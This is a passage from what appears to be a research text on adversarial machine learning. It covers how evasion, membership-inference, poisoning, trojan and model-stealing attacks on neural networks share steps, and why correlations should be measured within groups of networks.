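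Several narrower connections still hold because the attacks share steps. HopSkipJump is an evasion attack that a label-only membership attacker can also use, so both attackers get better results on a network where it finds the nearest boundary quickly. TrojanNN's search for a trigger is also close to an evasion attack. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker whose method needs access to the weights can use a stolen copy as a surrogate. None of these connections requires low gradient variance across training examples.

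Memorisation connects poisoning and membership inference more loosely. Memorising a wrong label lowers accuracy, while memorising a correct but unusual example mainly reveals that it was in the training data. Sharpness-aware training appears to make models memorise more unusual examples but not more noise, which would explain why these models resist label noise but leak more about membership.

Pang and colleagues' networks could provide a better test, because all seventeen faced all five attacks. The analysis should look for correlations within the searched networks and within the hand-designed networks separately, because combining the groups could create a correlation. If the groups were equally large and their averages differed by two standard deviations on both attacks, the correlation across all the networks would be 0.5 even if the attacks were unrelated within each group. A correlation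 within each group would show that designs weak against one attack tend to be weak against another.
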